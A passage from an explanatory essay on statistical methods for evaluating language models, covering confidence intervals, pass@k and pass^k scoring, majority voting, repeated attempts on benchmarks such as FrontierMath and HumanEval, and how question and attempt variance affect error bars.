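Other approaches also have limits. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly modifies whole texts and favours changes that raise a chosen score. When Yang and colleagues tried this on their word-appearance events, it found none rarer than about 1 in 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a modest set of test questions to the much larger number a model will receive in use. This works only if the test questions resemble the later ones.

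*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the model uses greedy decoding and only the inputs are random. It tests models of one to four layers on events with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Two of the methods it compares often gave estimates of zero for the rarest events, and another tended to overestimate. The method it proposes was less biased, but ranked second to the overestimating one when underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates. A safety auditor might well prefer to err on the high side, so there may be no single best method.

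The methods of Angell, Yang, Liu and their colleagues all need access to the model's internals. Someone who can only send questions to a hosted chatbot has to count outcomes across repeated attempts, and the rule of three applies.

### Comparing two models

Suppose one model solves a problem in 3 of 5 attempts and another in 1 of 5. Fisher's exact test gives the *p*-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good, given four successes in total. Those four successes could fall among the ten attempts in 210 ways, and in 110 of them the split between the models is at least as uneven as 3 to 1. The *p*-value is therefore 110/210, or 0.52. Researchers conventionally want a value below 0.05. With five attempts each, only 5 successes against 1, 4 against 0, or 5 against 0 would meet that standard.

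A high *p*-value doesn't show that the models are equal. If their true success rates were 60% and 40% and each made five attempts, the better model would score higher 63% of the time, tie 20% of the time, and score lower 17% of the time. It would have a statistically significant lead in less than 5% of such comparisons.

The chance that a test detects a real difference is called its power, and researchers often aim for 80%. A standard approximation for the number of attempts each model needs is

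$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Telling 60% from 40% takes about 95 attempts per model, or slightly more than 100 with Fisher's test, which is cautious. Because the difference is squared in the formula, smaller gaps are much more expensive to detect. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 385 attempts each.

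### Weighing evidence against prior beliefs

If one person thinks a model solves a problem half the time and another thinks it does so 1% of the time, a single success favours the first view by 0.50/0.01, or 50 to 1. A single failure favours the second by 0.99/0.50, or about 2 to 1. These likelihood ratios multiply across independent attempts, so it takes about six failures to cancel out one success.

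After one success and six failures, the two hypotheses are almost equally well supported, but neither explains the result well. A success rate of 14% would make that result at least six times as probable as either hypothesis does. The likelihood ratio doesn't show this because it compares only the hypotheses included in it.

What someone should believe after one success also depends on how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. Bayes' theorem multiplies the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, so someone who had considered the 1% rate a hundred times as likely as the 50% rate would still consider it twice as likely after one success.

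The same reasoning extends to every possible rate at once. A convenient way to describe a person's initial beliefs, known as a prior, is a Beta distribution. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which work roughly like successes and failures the person has already seen. After *s* real successes and *f* real failures, the updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*), with an average of

$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+s+f}$$

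Beta(1, 1) treats all rates as equally likely. With this prior, one success in one attempt gives an average of 2/3, a result that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century. Other priors lead to very different estimates from the same evidence:

| Prior | Average before any attempts | After 1 of 1 | After 6 of 10 | After 60 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 18% | 35% | 55% |
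| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 67% | 58% | 60% |
| Optimistic, Beta(9, 1) | 90% | 91% | 75% | 63% |

The sceptic's and the optimist's estimates start 80 percentage points apart and are still 73 points apart after one success. The gap falls to 40 points after ten attempts and 7 after a hundred. Each prior counts for as much as ten attempts, so one posted success can hardly change either person's mind. Both could be reasoning correctly and still disagree about what that success shows.

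### Error bars that are too short

Published evaluations of language models often have no error bars. When they do, the bars usually come from the normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. For a score with a fraction *p̂* correct, the 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

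If a model succeeds in 3 of 3 attempts, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though three attempts can't prove that the model never fails. With other scores from so few attempts, the interval can extend below 0% or above 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true rate. They drew 100 success rates at random between 0 and 100%, and for each rate simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The simulated tests had one answer per question, but the calculation is the same for repeated attempts at one question.

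Much of the shortfall comes from perfect scores and zeros. When all success rates are equally likely, so are all scores, so half the results on a three-question test will be 0 or 3. The intervals calculated from those scores have no width and always miss the true rate. With 100 questions, perfect scores and zeros occur about 2% of the time, which accounts for most of the 2.5-point shortfall. The shortfall would be much smaller for a model whose true rate is near the middle, so its size depends on how often models score near 0% or 100%.

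Bowyer and colleagues recommend either an interval from a Beta distribution with a uniform prior or the interval Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927. Wilson's interval also uses the bell curve, but it calculates the spread from each candidate rate instead of from the observed score, so its width is never zero. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), which tested how models respond to a single scenario, uses Wilson's interval for 30 results per condition. A score of 30 of 30 gives an interval of 88.6% to 100%, and 0 of 30 gives 0% to 11.4%.

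For one or two attempts, the Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage guarantee is worth having, although critics can fairly call the interval too wide for a large set of tests where average accuracy matters. Wilson's interval for 1 of 1 starts at 21%, so if a model's true rate were 20%, the interval would miss it whenever the single attempt succeeded. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the coverage of Wilson's interval fell to 89% at worst, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%, while the coverage of Clopper-Pearson almost always exceeded 95%.

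For comparing models, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation to Fisher's test, which they find too cautious in small samples. If one model succeeds in 3 of 5 attempts and another in 1 of 5, the calculation with uniform priors gives an 88% probability that the first is better, although the 95% interval for the difference still includes zero. This assumes that the two success rates are unrelated and that each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Two versions of the same model probably have similar rates, so 88% would be too high for them.

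The choice of estimation method affects the error bars more than it affects how the models rank. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proves that ranking models by a Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior gives the same order as ranking them by their average scores.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation is usually adequate for thousands of questions, but they decline to name a sample size above which it is safe. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, agrees that small evaluations need better intervals and also recommends Wilson's interval for a single success rate. The two papers disagree about how to compare two models that answer the same questions. In Arawjo's simulations, Douglas Bonett and Robert Price's adjusted version of the normal approximation had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues designed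 for this case, and it ran much faster. Both papers advise against the popular bootstrap method, which resamples the observed results, because its intervals are usually too narrow in small samples.

Arawjo's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 results. That is a sensible default for a tool that chooses its methods automatically, but the exact interval is valid even for a single attempt.

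## How repeated attempts are scored

Two common scores for repeated attempts at one question are the chance that at least one attempt succeeds and the chance that every attempt succeeds. If a chatbot solves a logic puzzle 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, these scores for eight attempts are 99.9% and 1.7%. Both are correct, but they support different claims about the chatbot.

### Four scores and what they support

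For a question with success rate *p*, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the attempts are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

With a single attempt both are equal to *p*, but they soon move apart.

| Success rate | pass@8 | pass@100 | pass^8 |
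|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 63% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 57% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| 60% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 1.7% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 92% |

A model that fails 99 times in 100 can have a pass@100 of 63%, which is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds nine times in ten will more often than not fail at least once in eight attempts.

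The other two scores reduce many attempts to one answer. A *majority vote* takes the most common final answer among *N* attempts. In *best-of-N*, a person or program picks one of the *N* outputs.

| Score | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Average over single attempts (pass@1) | Reliability claim: the model succeeds at this rate |
| pass@k | Existence claim: the model can produce a correct answer within *k* attempts |
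| pass^k | Reliability claim: the model can succeed *k* times in a row |
| Majority vote | Reliability claim about the model and the vote together |
| Best-of-N | Reliability claim about the model and whoever or whatever picks |

A claim that compares two models should use the same scoring measure and the same number of attempts for both. If *k* is large, a pass@k of zero is some evidence that a model lacks the capability being tested.

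A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for its questions, and the average success rate alone is not enough to calculate it. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, imagine a model A that has a 50% success rate on every question, and a model B that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Both average 50%, but A's pass@8 is 99.6% and its pass^8 is 0.4%, while B scores 50% on both.

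Real models seem to fall between A and B. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where an agent must handle the same request correctly every time. In their test, a language model plays the customer, the agent looks up and changes orders, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. A 61% success rate on every task would have given a pass^8 of only 2%, so GPT-4o must have been highly reliable on some tasks and poor on others. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80% of the problems. They used a low temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed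 it, so the share might be smaller at ordinary settings.

### Estimating pass@k

Testers never know the true success rate, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the formula that most researchers use. They were testing Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. For each problem they made *n* = 200 attempts, counted the *c* correct ones, and estimated pass@k as

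$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and two succeed. There are 252 possible groups of five attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Putting the observed 20% straight into 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup> gives 67%, but this method gives results that are too low on average, because an underestimate of *p* lowers the result more than an equally large overestimate raises it. The formula of Chen and colleagues is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions. The matching formula for pass^k, which Yao and colleagues use, divides the number of ways to choose *k* successes by the number of ways to choose any *k* attempts. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) points out that using the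 observed rate directly gives a pass^k that is too high on average. Both unbiased formulas need at least *k* attempts per question.

An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with success rates from 2.5% to 56%, and so with a pass@5 from 12% to 98%. If all ten attempts fail, the formula gives zero for every *k*, although the success rate could be as high as 31% and pass@5 as high as 84%.

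### Who picks the winner

Pass@k counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody could have told which one it was. Chen and colleagues compare this to having an "oracle" choose the best output. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the benchmark's own unit tests (short checks that run the code and compare the results) to select a program. When they instead selected the program whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average, it solved 44.5%, a gain of about 7 percentage points over one attempt, compared with about 40 using the tests.

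The 77.5% is a real ability if the user has such tests. A programmer who writes tests first can let software generate programs until one passes, without anyone knowing the solution in advance. The ability then belongs to the whole system of model, software and tests. But if a person who already knows the answer to a riddle asks a chatbot 100 times and picks out the correct reply, that shows one success in 100 attempts. A user who didn't know the answer could not have found it this way. If the person doesn't mention the other 99 attempts, readers can't tell that the reply was selected.

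A mathematician who doesn't know the answer may still be able to check a proposed one, as with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The result is then a joint achievement of the model and the mathematician, and the effort behind it includes the time spent checking wrong answers.

Automatic checkers also make mistakes. Suppose that on one problem a model writes a correct program 1% of the time and a wrong program that passes the tests another 1% of the time. About half the programs that pass will be wrong, however many attempts the model makes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this by selecting programs that passed HumanEval's original tests, then grading them with a much more thorough set. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by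 GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation. This is partly because problems that need many attempts are harder, and passes on them are more likely to be false. More attempts are much safer with a proof checker, which doesn't accept wrong proofs.

Majority voting needs no checker. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which popularized the method, took 40 outputs per question and found large gains in arithmetic for all four models it tested. The correct answer wins if it gets more votes than any other answer, even if that is less than half. If a model is right 30% of the time and spreads its errors over dozens of different answers, a large vote will almost always be right. But if it gives the same wrong answer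 40% of the time, a large vote will almost always pick that answer, even though the model's pass@10 is 97%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents this failure in small models on hard science questions, where taking more votes lowered accuracy. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) adds that a high pass@k can coexist with a smaller lead for the correct answer over the most common wrong one, so a change that improves either pass@k or majority-vote accuracy may harm the other.

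### Thousands of attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, the early study that drew most attention to repeated attempts, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave small and medium-sized open models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems solved at least once, which is the benchmark's pass@k. Gemma-2B's coverage of a set of competitive programming problems rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics problems. Coverage usually rose smoothly as attempts increased, but none of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

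Selecting a correct answer proved harder than generating one. On the mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried selecting its answers by majority vote and with a reward model, a second model trained to score outputs. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting can't select a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts.

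Coverage also depends on the answer key. Llama-3-70B produced the listed answer at least once for every grade-school mathematics problem but one, and the listed answer to that one was wrong. A model can also reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B reached the listed answer to a grade-school problem, and judged the reasoning valid in 96. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that right answers with wrong reasoning persisted however many samples the models produced, and were more common on harder benchmarks. The high rate of valid reasoning on grade-school problems may therefore not carry over to research mathematics.

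*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the gradual growth in coverage to problems with extremely low success rates. For any one problem with a fixed success rate, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Coverage across the whole benchmark grows more slowly because the model soon solves the easy problems, and further gains depend on the ones it almost never gets right.

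Predicting the results of many attempts from a few is risky. A problem with a 1% success rate and one with a 0.1% success rate will usually both show no successes in 16 attempts, but over 1,000 attempts the model is almost certain to solve the first and has only a 63% chance of solving the second. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that this is a general limit. Testing more problems with the same number of attempts doesn't remove the ambiguity, but making more attempts at each problem can. They reanalysed four sets of results from *Large Language Monkeys* to see how well 16 attempts per problem would determine the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000. The highest share compatible with the data was between 1.5 and 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and benchmark. Predictions can still be useful, but they depend on an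 assumption about how many very hard problems there are.

Large values of *k* also reward guessing. Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, and within 8,192 attempts the model had answered every problem correctly at least once. Guessing at random among 30 equally likely answers gives an 89% chance of hitting the right one within 64 attempts. Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting the share of problems on which a model's success rate reaches a given threshold. Across five types of mathematics problem, the same model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths.

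### Pooled runs on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so guessing rarely works. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports the results of running GPT-5 32 times on the 290 problems in the three easier tiers. GPT-5 solved 29% of them in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5.

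Epoch AI pooled these results with about 95 runs of other models and setups. Together, the runs solved 57% of the problems at least once. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other runs solved, whereas 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it could search the web. Epoch AI guessed that rerunning all these models indefinitely would not raise the total above 70%.

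Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no run had solved, to look for any it might solve with more tries. All 1,000 attempts failed. By the rule of three, 100 failures on a problem still allow a success rate of up to 3%. In Epoch AI's example, a model that gets each of a problem's ten steps right half the time would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving it once.

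Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers tests from late 2025 on the benchmark's hardest problems. Two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six of 48 problems, a score of 13%. Only four of the six were the same in both runs, so together the runs solved eight different problems.

These figures are now out of date. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on a revised version of Tier 4, where GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. Epoch AI had suggested that if new models solved only problems that some earlier run had already solved, they would be more reliable but would not be solving anything new. The earlier runs had together solved 57% of the problems. If the problem set has changed little, at least 30 of Fable 5's 87 percentage points must therefore come from problems that none of those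 runs had solved.

### Eleven attempts at one problem

Scores don't show how close the failed attempts came. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki contributed a Tier 4 problem whose official solution has seven steps, and he analysed eleven independent attempts at it by one model in *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*. He describes the steps only in general terms to keep the solution secret.

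| Step | Found fully | Found partly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a simpler structure inside the problem | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2. Compute a key number | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 3. Recognise that the objects belong to a special class | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 4. Derive related objects | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 5. Express the count in terms of those objects | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Work out which cases meet the conditions | 3 | 4 | 4 |
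| 7. Use a symmetry to simplify the final sum | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Only one of the eleven attempts got the right answer, and it was the only one to find steps 3, 5 and 7 fully. A reader who saw just one of the other ten might conclude that the model was far from a solution or close to one, depending on the attempt. The count of correct answers is more reliable than the rest of the table, because Naskręcki produced the analysis with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and whether an attempt "partly" found a step is a matter of judgement.

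These eleven attempts would score very differently under the four methods. Only one succeeded, so the estimated pass@11 is 100% and the estimated pass^11 is zero. A majority vote would have failed, because two attempts gave the answer zero and one gave the correct number. Best-of-11 would have worked if someone had chosen the answer using the answer key. Choosing by the model's own confidence would have been much harder, because the model expressed doubt in every attempt and called its correct answer "our best guess".

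One success in eleven attempts is compatible with success rates from 0.2% to 41%. The successful attempt is labelled "Final", so the attempts may have stopped because it succeeded. If they did, one in eleven would tend to overstate the true rate.

### The Bayesian case against pass@k

*Don't Pass@k* argues against ranking models by pass@k because it is too noisy when attempts are few. It proposes instead a Bayesian estimate of a model's average success rate, with an interval around it, and a rule against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap.

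To compare the methods, the researchers gave models 80 attempts at every question in four mathematics competitions. They checked how many attempts a ranking of 11 models needed before it matched the order after all 80 and stayed the same. On the Harvard-MIT tournament questions, the Bayesian ranking needed 44 attempts on average, and the best of the pass@k rankings needed about 70. On questions from a Brown University contest, the Bayesian ranking needed 27 and the best pass@k ranking about 49. On questions from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, even the Bayesian ranking often did not settle within 80 attempts.

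Models with similar true averages are hard to rank by any method. In a simulation with 30 questions and two models whose true averages were 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 attempts per question ranked them correctly only 84% of the time. Reaching 95% took about 200 attempts per question.

The weak point of the argument is its "gold standard" ranking, which is the order by average accuracy over 80 attempts, or pass@1. The tests therefore measure how quickly each score recovers the pass@1 ranking, so it isn't surprising that an estimate of pass@1 does best. A pass@8 ranking that disagrees may be noisy, or it may be correct by another standard. For example, Dragoi and colleagues' models A and B would tie on pass@1 however many attempts they made, but A is far ahead on pass@8.

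Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give an example of why both pass@1 and pass@k are worth reporting. They summarise pass@1 as typical performance in one attempt, pass@k as whether "retries rescue the task", and pass^k as whether success is consistent. They tested an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, on simulated business tasks before and after extra training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. The training raised its single-attempt success rate in all five areas, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support. With five attempts per task, the overall difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it had almost disappeared. Pass@1 alone would not have shown this narrowing. They interpret it as evidence that the training mainly made the model more reliable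 on tasks it could already sometimes do.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, warns that a model's pass@1 can rise while its pass@256 falls, and recommends reporting the score at several values of *k*. Pass@1 and pass^k matter to a company that gives an agent one chance to handle each refund, while pass@k matters to a mathematician who can run thousands of attempts through a proof checker.

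The critics are right that pass@k from a few attempts is a poor way to decide which model is better at a single attempt. This justifies making more attempts and reporting the uncertainty, but not dropping the score. Bayesian methods can also estimate pass@k. With a uniform prior, two successes in ten attempts give an average pass@5 of 71%, between the shortcut's estimate of 67% and the unbiased estimate of 78%.

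### Charts that mix the scores

A chart is misleading if one bar shows a single attempt and the bar next to it shows the best of many. A model that solves each problem 20% of the time has a pass@8 of 83%. If a chart showed that score next to the pass@1 of a model that solves each problem 60% of the time, the weaker model would look better.

A chart in *Large Language Monkeys* compares results from repeated and single attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's coverage rises to 56% after 250 attempts per problem. The best published result at the time was 43%, which CodeStory Aide achieved with one attempt per problem.

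| System | One attempt | 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 15.9% | 56% |
| CodeStory Aide | 43% | Not reported |

Only the single-attempt scores in this table are directly comparable, and DeepSeek's is 27 points lower than CodeStory Aide's. CodeStory Aide would probably also have solved more problems with 250 attempts. DeepSeek's 56% also relied on the benchmark's own tests to identify successful attempts. For 11.3% of the problems, those tests did not always give the same verdict on the same code, so each attempt was another chance to pass by luck. Brown and colleagues got similar results after removing these problems.

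Brown and colleagues state clearly that the 43% comes from a single attempt, and they were arguing that many cheap attempts can compete with one expensive attempt. Their cost comparison, in which all the models used the same supporting software, is a fairer test of that claim. Five DeepSeek attempts per problem solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. This result is useful to a buyer who has good tests. But someone who saw only the 56% and the 43% could easily conclude that DeepSeek was the better programmer.

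## From one question to a general ability

If a chatbot solves a logic puzzle in 60 of 100 new chats, its success rate on that puzzle is probably between 50% and 70%. It might still solve another logic puzzle 95% of the time, or 5%. The hundred attempts don't show that the chatbot solves logic puzzles in general about 60% of the time, because they all used the same puzzle.

### Variation between questions and within them

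A model's average score depends on luck in the attempts and on which questions the tester picked. The *within-question variance* measures how much attempts at the same question differ. It is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the questions, where *p* is the success rate on a question. The *between-question variance* measures how much success rates differ between questions.

Two sets of questions can have the same average score but differ in how much results vary between attempts at one question and how much they vary between questions. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example. A group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about small tables of data and questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Repeated attempts at the same question agreed more often for the table problems, but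 success also varied more from one table problem to another. Many attempts at a single table problem would therefore be a worse guide to its whole set than many attempts at a single logic question.

Suppose a tester draws *m* questions at random from a large pool and makes *k* independent attempts at each. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}/k}{m}$$

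The standard error is the square root of the score's variance. It is the typical distance between the score and the model's average success rate over the whole pool of questions. More attempts per question reduce only the within-question part of the variance, while more questions reduce both the within-question and between-question parts.

Take a model with a between-question variance of 0.12 and a within-question variance of 0.09, which would fit an average success rate of 70%.

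| Questions | Attempts at each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points |
| 1 | 1 | 46 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 35 points |

A thousand attempts give a standard error of 1.4 points if each is at a different question, but 35 points if they are all at the same one. With only one question, the tester also can't measure how much questions differ, so they can't tell how large the error is.

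Repeating one question would be enough to measure a model's general ability if the model had the same success rate on every question. Dragoi and colleagues' imaginary model A is like this, solving each question half the time. But a tester would have to try other questions to find out that the rate was the same.

### How much repetition helps in practice

Zhou and colleagues also measured both variances in the study of 99 programming problems mentioned earlier. They first posted the study in June 2026 and later revised it. They took the problems from the 100 newest free ones on LeetCode, a programming practice site, and used the site's own tests to judge the results. The 16 models attempted each problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one.

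The researchers calculated a *variance ceiling*, the largest factor by which repetition could ever reduce the variance of a score:

$$1 + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

In the example above, the ceiling is 1.75. For the 14 models that ran with consistent settings, it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 with the detailed prompt, and the median was 1.34. A confidence interval's width depends on the square root of the variance, so even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%.

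It is tempting to treat five attempts at 99 problems as 495 independent attempts. GPT-4.1 solved 59.6% of them, and the width of the 95% interval around that score depends heavily on what it is supposed to cover:

| Interval | Width |
|---|---|
| Treating all 495 attempts as independent | 8.6 points |
| Covering new problems of the same kind | 18.2 points |
| Covering only these 99 problems | 4.1 points |

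The simple interval should be about twice as wide for a claim about programming ability, and half as wide for a claim about these particular problems. When the researchers allowed for the choice of problems, they could not reliably separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

If new problems cost nothing, a tester with a fixed number of attempts should use each one on a different problem. But people have to write and check new problems, and the researchers estimate that five attempts per problem becomes best when a new problem costs roughly 70 to 90 times as much as an attempt. For a pilot, they recommend two or three attempts per problem, mainly because testers can't separate the variance between problems from the variance between attempts at the same problem if they try each problem only once.

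The ceiling may be higher elsewhere, because here the low temperature reduced chance variation and few of the problems were of middling difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through the case where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The between-question variance is then 1/12 and the within-question variance 1/6, so the ceiling is 3. Compared with one attempt per question, two attempts reduce the variance of the mean score by a third, four by half, and six by five-ninths, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

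### Error bars for whole benchmarks

Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends averaging the attempts at each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages. He advises against lowering the temperature to make scores look steadier. On true-or-false questions with evenly spread success rates, greedy decoding rounds every rate to 0 or 100%, which removes the within-question variance but triples the between-question variance. It can also change the average score, which would rise from 67% to 75% if the rates ran evenly from 33% to 100%.

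The standard error needs a further correction when questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss several questions about it. Miller therefore uses *clustered standard errors*, which account for how strongly scores within a group are correlated. The correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points for one set of DROP results, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points for a set of 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages.

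When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question. The variance of the average difference is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{m}$$

The covariance is positive if the models tend to do badly on the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise without extra data. In one of Miller's examples, pairing the scores cuts the variance by a third, and about 970 questions are then enough to detect a difference of three percentage points 80% of the time. These methods use the normal approximation, so Bowyer and colleagues' warnings about small benchmarks apply to them.

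Repetition is more useful in a paired comparison than for a single model's score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, once the scores were paired, chance in the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, the smallest difference that would count as statistically significant was typically:

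| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one attempt per problem | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged over repeated attempts | 8 points |
| Paired scores, one attempt per problem | 8 points |
| Paired scores, averaged over repeated attempts | 2 to 4 points |

This is compatible with the low ceiling that Zhou and colleagues found. Their ceiling applies to one model's score, which is affected by the difficulty of the questions no matter how often the model repeats them. Subtracting one model's scores from another's removes most of that effect, so chance makes up a larger share of what is left.

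### The fixed-effect fallacy

The wording of a question is also one of many possible choices. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, in which a researcher assumes that other words would give the same result as the ones in the experiment. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain it with a thought experiment. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter picks some of each, tests many people, and finds that they spell the nouns better. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results can be statistically significant because they are true of the words tested, even though neither is true of nouns and verbs in general.

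The three Microsoft researchers looked for the same problem in GPT-4, then a leading model. They asked it to count items in lists, find the largest number or the median, sort numbers, and multiply. They normally ran 500 trials for each version of a task and collected about 37,000 responses in total.

In the basic counting task, GPT-4 had to count the mangoes in a randomly ordered list of roughly equal numbers of mangoes and peaches. One variation put the question after the list instead of before it. Another replaced the fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra", and a third made about 70% of the items mangoes.

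| Items in list | Basic task | Question after the list | Different words | 70% mangoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% | 53.6% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 7.4% | 19.0% |

For 20 items, moving the question raised accuracy by 28 percentage points, much more than the usual margin of error of about 4 points for 500 trials. The 500 trials used 500 random lists, so they averaged out differences between lists. But each version had only one wording, so the margin of error could not cover differences between wordings.

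The effects were also hard to predict from how humans do arithmetic. Attaching a person's name to each of 11 numbers raised GPT-4's accuracy at finding the median from 68% to 90%, but lowered its accuracy at sorting from 95% to 52%. Swapping the order of a two-digit and a four-digit number changed its accuracy at multiplying them from 69% to 80%.

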